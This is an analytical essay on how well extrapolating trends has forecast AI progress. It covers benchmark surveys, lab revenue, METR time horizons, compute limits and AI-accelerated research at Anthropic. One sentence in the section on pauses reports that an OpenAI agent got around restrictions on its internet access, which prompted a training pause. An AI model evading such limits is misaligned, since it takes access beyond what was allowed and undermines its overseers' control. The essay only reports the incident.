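We can't tell from a median forecast who used a trend, but some respondents explained their answers. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution, Epoch AI found that people with forecasts between 0.9 and 1.2 relied most on past rates of improvement. The outcome was 1.13. Those who guessed lower gave little reasoning, and those who guessed higher expected companies to train their models for such tasks. Some predicted scores above 1.82, the highest that the benchmark's designers thought possible. The forecasters who extrapolated didn't all agree, because they chose different data to measure the rate. The outcome is approximate because the model that was scored took only five of the seven tasks.

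Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Of the few dozen people who explained their forecasts, many said that the tasks were hard instead of extending the past scores. Others thought that companies would keep high scores quiet, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Only the people who ignored the past scores may have failed to account for growth.

Respondents also started from an outdated score. AI Digest told them that the best score on Cybench was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later found that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Starting from 45%, the same gain would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

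Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some argued that scores usually climb quickly once a benchmark is partly solved, and that companies work especially hard on this one. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and finds the lower result puzzling. The models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required a single model to solve slightly more than all of them combined.

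The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by accident. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. People who had already answered had a median forecast roughly 30 points below the eventual outcome. Those who answered afterwards had seen the jump, expected too much further progress, and were about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups gave a forecast of 40%, which was more accurate than either group's own.

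These respondents chose to take part, and their success might reflect their optimism more than their method. Optimists who guess high will look good in a year of fast AI progress, even if they don't extrapolate. Two results count against this explanation. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be due to chance. General optimism should also have produced high revenue forecasts, but those were far too low.

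### Where the revenue forecast went wrong

The revenue question was about the combined *annualised revenue* of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue times twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than the year's total. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

Epoch AI doubts that many respondents misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, although $16 billion would have been a good forecast of that. OpenAI expected a little more than $13 billion for the year, according to Lee (2025), in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, and Anthropic took in $4.59 billion, according to the share-sale documents summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). But of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full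 year. The starting figures were annualised too, so anyone who multiplied them by a growth factor got an annualised forecast even if they had misunderstood the question.

The starting figures caused more trouble. AI Digest listed $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, a total of $4.7 billion. But the OpenAI figure dated from August 2024. By the end of December, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, which brought the total to about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from the listed $4.7 billion, so we can separate the effect of the old starting point from that of the growth rate.

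| Calculation | Result | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast: $4.7 billion × 3.4 | $16 billion | – |
| Corrected start, same growth: $6.4 billion × 3.4 | $21.8 billion | 1.36 times |
| Corrected start, actual growth: $6.4 billion × 4.75 | $30.4 billion | 1.40 times |

Each mistake therefore accounts for about half of the error. Epoch AI puts more weight on the growth mistake, because many of the explanations mentioned growth of only two to three times a year. Even tripling the corrected starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

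Respondents could have avoided most of the error by using the numbers AI Digest gave them. It had also listed OpenAI's revenue for December 2023, $1.6 billion, so they could see that revenue had grown 2.25-fold, to $3.6 billion, in the eight months to August 2024. At that rate, it would have reached 3.6 × 2.25² = $18.2 billion after another 16 months, in December 2025. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in 15 months and at that rate would have reached $6.3 billion. The total is about $25 billion, which removes two-thirds of the error on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters could have done this without knowing that the OpenAI figure was old, as long as they counted the months from its date.

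Extrapolating each company's revenue separately also matters. When one company grows much faster than another, their combined growth rate rises as the faster one becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither speeds up. Applying a single past growth rate to the total misses this increase. Anthropic supplied about a seventh of the combined revenue at the end of 2024 and almost a third a year later.

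Forecasters who could revise their answers did so. The same question ran on Metaculus as *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024). In February 2025 its median was $15.7 billion, almost the same as the survey's. By August, the Metaculus estimate had risen to $29.9 billion, very close to the outcome. Only 7 people had answered in February and 13 by August, but the change suggests the first forecasts were low because forecasters lacked information that arrived within months.

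### Revenue forecasts for 2026

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project announced a second survey, run with AI Digest and open until 25 January 2026. The survey covered revenue, benchmarks, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Nobody can score its forecasts until 2026 ends, but other forecasts and revenue reports already give some idea of how well extrapolation has worked.

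Epoch AI fitted constant growth rates to the past revenue of OpenAI (3.4 times a year) and Anthropic (10 times a year). It projected that Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's in August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027, but warned that such high rates often fall as companies grow. The table applies these rates to the companies' revenue at the end of 2025.

| | End of 2025 | Date in 2026 | Trend | Reported |
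|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9 billion | End of July | $34 billion | Over $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $20 billion | End of September | $50 billion | About $50 billion |
| OpenAI | $20 billion | End of November | $61 billion | $50 billion |

Anthropic was nearly twice as far along as the trend implied, based on revenue figures in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was exactly on its trend in September and then stopped growing for two months. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the slowdown largely to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI had itself expected nearly the trend figure, and its November revenue was almost 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter.

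The same method, applied in the same year to two companies selling the same kind of product, therefore gave one forecast that was far too low and another that was too high. We should expect errors in both directions if extrapolation is unbiased, though two cases can't establish that it is. Anthropic's growth has also slowed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter and around 47% in the third. If the third-quarter rate lasted a year, revenue would grow 4.7-fold, less than half the old trend.

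Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 60% chance that it would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion. Her forecast for 2025 had been far too low. This one is likely to be somewhat too low as well, but by much less, because OpenAI's $50 billion in November and four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion already add up to $118 billion without xAI. She described her forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure. A fivefold increase would be about $152 billion, which now looks too high. Her forecast for METR's time horizon did worse. She wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March she already thought it too conservative.

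Lee gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet their revenue goals for 2026. OpenAI's goal was $30 billion. It took in nearly $7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, so it should exceed the goal even if revenue doesn't grow in the fourth. A company can therefore beat a target it set a year ago but still fall short of the trend.

These comparisons depend on numbers that the companies define themselves. When customers buy models through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, but OpenAI counts only its own share, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Press reports can also be badly wrong. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI was approaching $70 billion, while the later Wall Street Journal report implies about $50 billion at that time. A forecaster who started from the higher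 figure would have been 40% too high before choosing a growth rate.

### Extrapolating the inputs

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI progress by counting *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. He expected training compute, algorithmic efficiency and improvements after training each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2. Together, they would increase effective compute about 32-fold a year.

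His rate for training compute has held up. Extrapolating from GPT-4's training compute at that rate gives 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations by the release of Grok 4, and Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 1.6 times as high. Rough estimates for the OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2025 were a third to a half of what his rate predicts, so the result depends on the company. His other two rates are much harder to check because published estimates of efficiency differ widely.

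Aschenbrenner also extrapolated AI revenue. OpenAI's revenue had reached about $2 billion in February 2024 after doubling every six months. At that pace, the leading company's revenue would reach $64 billion in August 2026, and Anthropic's passed $65 billion at the end of July. The match is partly luck, since he had measured OpenAI's growth, not Anthropic's. Aschenbrenner actually expected $100 billion by the middle of 2026. He had rounded the figure for early 2025 up to $10 billion and extrapolated from there, so his forecast was too high even though the growth rate was nearly right.

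A 2026 scorecard reviewed eight of the main predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* two years after its publication. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, and the other four were still open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind and fade, which Aschenbrenner could not have extrapolated from a growth curve.

### A forecast that ran too fast

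The AI Futures Project overestimated the pace of progress, the opposite error from the revenue forecasters. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of programmers early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened, estimating for each measure how fast progress was relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

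The parts differed a great deal:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of compute | – | Mostly on pace |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | – | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

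The time horizon forecast has two grades because the chart that the AI Futures Project first published contained an error. Progress was slightly faster than in a typical run of the project's model that matched the scenario, but well behind the line on that chart.

The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, where the scenario did well. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. The graders instead averaged within each category first, because they are mostly unsure about what a given amount of compute will achieve, not how much there will be. This lowers the overall figure, but it makes sense for a scenario about what AI can do.

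One low grade came from a revised estimate of the starting point. The scenario included estimates of how much AI already sped up AI research. A later METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, and the authors then lowered their starting estimate. The AI Futures Project wrote in reply to a reader that this revision arguably made the grade too harsh, since the speed-up did grow during the year.

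In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. Part of this increase may come from the group no longer grading older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where the SWE-bench forecast had been one of the worst. Revenue, by contrast, moved further ahead of the forecast. The scenario predicted that the leading company would have revenue of $55 billion a year by 2026, and Anthropic passed that by July. The scenario's valuation of $2.5 trillion still looks high. Anthropic aimed for $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares in November, and by early December they traded 45% above the listing price. If it listed at the valuation it wanted, it was worth about $2 trillion by then.

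Some of the people behind the scenario did well in the AI Digest survey. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and his colleague Thomas Larsen 16th. Both did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. Their good results on the other questions suggest that forecasters can predict one year's benchmarks accurately and still write a scenario in which progress is too fast overall.

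### When the forecast itself speeds up

*AI 2027* should not count as a plain extrapolation. Its authors expected AI to speed up AI research, so growth accelerates over the course of the scenario. The doubling time then shrinks, and even a small reduction soon makes a huge difference. Suppose a quantity doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

| After | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
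|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8× | 10× |
| 2 years | 64× | 415× |
| 3 years | 512× | 3.8 million× |

The accelerating formula reaches infinity after 40 months, so it must fail before then. After one year, however, the two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.3, less than a typical one-year error for many technologies. One year of good results therefore supports both forecasts almost equally, and we can't use them to decide whether to expect acceleration.

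The time horizon will soon provide a stronger test. Its growth in 2025 matched the scenario's typical model run, but that run reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. In early May, the record was 3.1 hours, so it would have to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours. Eli Lifland had hedged against such an error. The AI Futures Project's original model predicted that AI would outperform the best programmers in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he thought the model might contain mistakes he hadn't found.

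The group now gives most weight to a measure that depends less on acceleration, *coding uplift*, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, with the extra speed (the uplift minus one) doubling every five months, and thinks that AI could replace the engineers at an uplift of 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. But the starting point is again uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low. From 1.2, reaching 20 at the same rate would take 33 months, so the date would be uncertain by a year even if the growth rate were right.

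## When the growth rate itself changes

The fourth premise is that building growth into a forecast is enough to remove the error caused by neglecting it. That requires choosing a growth rate that will hold until the date being forecast. METR's time-horizon chart shows how much a forecast depends on this choice. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it published doubling times for three periods in the same data. The table applies each doubling time to a 50% horizon of five hours, roughly the longest at the time.

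| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 86 hours |

A forecaster who assumed no growth would be too low by a factor of 3.6 if the slowest published rate held, and one who used the slowest rate would be too low by a factor of 4.7 if the fastest held. Choosing the wrong published rate can therefore cause as large an error as ignoring growth.

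METR had not retested the oldest models on the new tasks, so it combined its new results with older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to get the 196-day figure. On a logarithmic scale, the combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, as they would if growth had sped up. METR had already mentioned a possible speed-up starting in 2024 in its original report, but that estimate used only six data points, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*.

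### How much of the past to use

A forecaster who fits a growth rate to only a few recent models may mistake noise for a change, but using the whole record may hide a real one. Suppose the time horizon doubled twice a year until a year ago and has doubled three times a year since. Each year's growth also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. If the forecaster averages growth over the past m years, chance gives her estimate a typical error of 0.8/√m, and the years before the change lower the estimate by 1 − 1/m. The table shows the combined error in doublings a year, calculated as the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

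| Years of data | Typical error if the rate never changed | Typical error if it rose a year ago |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Seven years of data give the best estimate when the growth rate is steady but the worst after a recent change, when no window does well. The forecaster can't easily tell whether the rate has changed. Three doublings in a year when she expected two is 1.25 standard deviations above average, and a result that high happens by chance about one year in ten.

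A forecaster who can choose the window may pick the one that gives the answer she already believes. To guard against this, she can start the window at a known change in how developers build models, or test each window's trend on data she didn't use to fit it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test of the second kind. The analysts fitted eight types of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

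On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The first starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also began using more compute to generate answers and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, so the data can't separate these causes. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be why newer training methods helped less. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the growth rate would be hard to detect.

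Several other curves fit the data almost as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine the current rate precisely. Curves that agree over six months can differ greatly after three years. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

Growth in training compute for frontier language models, by contrast, fits a single rate of about fivefold a year since 2020. A forecaster in mid-2024 who knew that rate exactly, and converted it into ECI points based on past experience, would still have underestimated the gains in ECI.

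### A forecast withdrawn within weeks

In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes how her forecast based on the time-horizon trend went wrong. On 14 January 2026, she forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

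Over one year, these three numbers correspond to doubling times of 7.6, 5.3 and 4.0 months. She therefore gave only a 20% chance that growth would be faster than one doubling every four months. METR had published a doubling time of about four months for software tasks the previous July, and two weeks after her forecast it published the 89-day figure. Her median was still reasonable given what she knew, since averaging the number of doublings at the old rate and at a four-month doubling time gives 27 hours.

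In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The record would have reached that level around the middle of the year on Cotra's median path. She wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and that she now expected over 100 hours by the end of the year if METR could measure it.

One model is weak evidence for such a large revision, especially when the estimate is this uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and the upper end was already far above Cotra's 80th percentile for December. Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".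 The central estimates give a doubling time of 3.4 months between OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, and Opus 4.6. Using the ends of the Opus 4.6 interval gives doubling times of 2.1 and 4.7 months.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the model to fail. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and it needs those harder tasks to locate that point. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated. METR had also estimated the human times for many of the longest tasks instead of measuring them.

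Cotra had better evidence than the 12-hour figure. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler from very precise specifications, which would take people weeks or months. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her conclusion holds even if the true horizon in February was well below 12 hours.

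Cotra also gave a reason why time horizons might grow faster even if the models don't improve any faster. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but a team can split a month-long project, and almost every project that takes years consists of smaller pieces. If every large project could be divided this way, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague suggested measuring the calendar time that a large team would need instead. The choice of measure had made little difference for tasks of up to about 20 hours, the longest in METR's set, but it could make a large difference for longer ones.

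### How a small change in the rate moves a distant date

The AI Futures Project changed its rate a few weeks later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland lowered their doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. They did so after re-examining the older data, and because METR's new tasks showed faster growth than the old ones and recent models had kept to the faster trend since 2024.

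Shortening the doubling time by six weeks affects every remaining doubling. Growth from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings, which would last 57 months at a constant 5.5 months each and 42 months at 4 months each. Kokotajlo also decided that AI could replace a company's programmers at an 80% horizon of one year instead of three, which removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median date for that milestone moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is less than the constant-rate figures imply, because growth in his model speeds up over time. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

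We should expect these revisions from forecasters who extrapolate and check their rates. The size of the revisions also shows that a few months of data could change the spreadsheet's most important entry by a quarter.

### METR's new measurements in November

METR published new measurements of public models on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. The main results are that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth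 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year. This is slower than the 17-fold growth in METR's January table for models since 2024, and faster than the 6.9-fold growth since 2023. For public models, 2026 looks like a continuation of the faster trend rather than a second acceleration, though the new tasks make the comparison with January inexact.

Cotra's original forecast was too low. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached her 80th percentile in September, almost four months early. Her revised guess of over 100 hours may be slightly too high, because doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in early September would give about 85 hours at the end of December.

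Two outside analyses suggest that METR's growth rate is more reliable than its individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exact although it averages only the successful attempts and sometimes has very few. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals for time horizons by 14%, and including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Correcting horizons that are all too low by the same factor raises the trend line without making it steeper. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any milestone by a little over four months.

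ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, who finish faster than other people would. The longest tasks would then appear shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it was.

The other analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how task difficulty rises with the time humans need. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If ability improved steadily, time horizons would therefore grow faster while models passed through the easy range.

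The dates don't fit this explanation of the recent speed-up. In Lee's figures, the record rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, a doubling every 6.3 months, which took it through most of the easy range. It then rose to 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling every 3.7 months. Each doubling was harder by then, so correcting for difficulty makes the acceleration look larger.

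Most of these results concern tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR found models weaker on tasks that need judgement, and its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A growth rate measured on well-specified tasks may not apply to other work.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

METR's other report that month describes how Anthropic's models began improving faster even though the company's training compute did not begin growing faster. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The results they studied included scores for three unreleased models on the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown 1.9 times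 as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR thought none of these could explain why it lasted.

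The change is large enough to spoil a one-year forecast. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five more ECI points double the 80% time horizon. Suppose Anthropic had been gaining 14 points a year, like the frontier as a whole, and its rate then rose by a factor of 1.9. After a year, it would have gained 12.6 extra points, or 2.5 extra doublings. The time horizon would be nearly six times what a forecaster using the old rate had predicted, even if they had forecast compute perfectly.

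Some of the best-informed forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

It is less certain that the rate has doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 1.3 times the one METR measured for those years, the speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which it can't keep doing once it reaches the front.

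A single unusually good model can also look like a change in the growth rate. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year, and one release adds 7 extra points. Growth that year is 21 points, 1.5 times the old rate. Anyone who extrapolates from that year will expect another 21 points the next year, although the company may go back to gaining 14. According to thezvi, Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a one-off jump at its Mythos model. The newest unreleased models make this less likely, because they lie on the steeper line. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5.

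Naam summarises a different explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, since money also buys experiments, data and staff. If they are right, a forecaster could have anticipated part of the speed-up by following Anthropic's total spending, but not by following only training compute.

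Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. Critics quoted by Mother Jones question whether an organisation that needs a company's cooperation can act as a check on it.

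The 1.9 figure is therefore a weak basis for a forecast. But if even the bottom of METR's range is right, knowing how fast training compute grows wasn't enough to predict how fast Anthropic's models would improve.

### What could slow the growth of compute

Compute growth can change too, and the known pressures on it are mostly downward. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained its flagship GPT-5, released in August 2025, on less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, probably because post-training a smaller model gave better returns. GPT-5 was still much more capable, by about as much as the frontier usually gains in a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. The frontier trend in compute didn't break, because xAI had released the much larger Grok 4 a month earlier, but a forecaster who extrapolated only from OpenAI's models would have overestimated GPT-5's compute.

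Longer training runs have supplied part of the growth, and they can't keep getting longer. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start now with today's chips and methods or wait and start with better ones. Suppose better chips and methods make each month of training g times as productive every year, and a run can't switch to them partway through. The result of a run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date is then proportional to

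L × g^(−L)

The best length for a training run, L, is 1/ln g years, where g is the combined yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency and chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI's growth rates for these are 3 and 1.49, so g is about 4.5 and the best length is eight months. If the longest runs have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year from GPT-3's two weeks, they now last about four months and will reach eight around the end of 2028. Once they stop getting longer, growth in compute will slow from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster. After three years at that rate, compute would be 46 times its starting level instead of 125.

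The supply of chips sets another limit. If training compute grows fivefold a year and runs get 1.4 times longer, the computing power a run uses at any moment must grow 3.6-fold. The total computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share of the world's chips rises by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If that share were 5% today, for example, the largest run would need all the chips in a little over eight years, or in just over four if runs stopped getting longer but compute still grew fivefold. In practice the limit would arrive sooner, since companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

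Electricity grows more slowly still. LEAP's median expert expects data-centre capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or 17% a year. AI can take capacity from other uses for a while, and new chips do more computation per watt, but neither can keep up with the growth of training compute indefinitely.

Money hasn't run short yet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 59% of its $17 billion revenue. Both were growing at least fourfold a year, so the company could pay for the growth out of sales. If revenue growth slowed, Anthropic would have to slow its spending growth too or spend a rising share of revenue. If spending still grew fourfold a year while revenue only doubled, it would exceed revenue in about nine months. OpenAI, whose annualised revenue didn't grow between September and November, may face that choice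 first. Investors can cover the difference for a time, but only if they expect growth to resume.

METR looked for obstacles of this kind at Anthropic and found no sign of a major one in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

The speed-up in time horizons may also be partly temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. A small part of a budget can grow much faster than the whole, but not for long. If reinforcement learning used 3% of training compute and its share rose tenfold a year, it would reach 100% in about 18 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total compute. METR's 3.6-month doubling time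 suggests that any such slowdown hadn't begun by autumn 2026.

### Pauses and agreements to go slower

Companies can also slow training by choice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September it paused more training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. These pauses didn't hold up its releases for long. By December its newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi found more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful (*AI #197*).

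A short pause barely affects a long forecast. With fivefold annual growth, a two-week delay leaves compute 6% lower than it would otherwise have been, and a six-month delay leaves it 55% lower. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the percentage gap stays the same. A lasting agreement to go slower would matter far more. If it reduced growth from fivefold to threefold a year, compute after three years would be 27 times its starting level instead of 125 times.

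Such an agreement no longer seems far-fetched. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Forecasters cannot predict the outcome of this dispute by extrapolating past compute.

### Why many forecasters would miss a slowdown together

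When most forecasters neglected growth, they guessed too low if the trend simply continued. Forecasters who extrapolate the trend are right if it continues, so their remaining shared errors come from changes in the growth rate. Using a large panel does little to reduce these errors, because members who take their rate from the same dashboard will make the same mistake.

For compute, a slowdown seems the more likely of these shared errors. Growth is the product of several inputs, and if any one of them stalls, the total slows unless another speeds up to compensate. A slowdown could also cause a larger error. If growth rose from fivefold to eightfold a year, a three-year forecast at the old rate would be too low by a factor of about 4. If growth stopped, the forecast would be too high by a factor of 125.

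The record of capabilities gives less reason to expect a slowdown. The clearest changes of rate since 2023, with reasoning models and then perhaps at Anthropic, were both upward. Many forecasters have responded to the second. After METR's report, Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all" (quoted in Mother Jones). thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. These revisions depend heavily on the same partly redacted report about one company. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, the forecasts that extrapolated its new rate will all be too high.

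This applies only to forecasters who use the faster rates. In the spring, the median forecast of LEAP's experts implied growth no faster than the old seven-month doubling time, so it would still be too low if growth continued at its current rate.

A slowdown in the growth of training compute might also take a long time to show up in the published rate, because recent data are sparse. One that began in 2026 might not appear yet. Forecasters therefore have to judge the risk from money, chips and policy instead of waiting for the published rate to fall.

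## Why known inputs do not fix results

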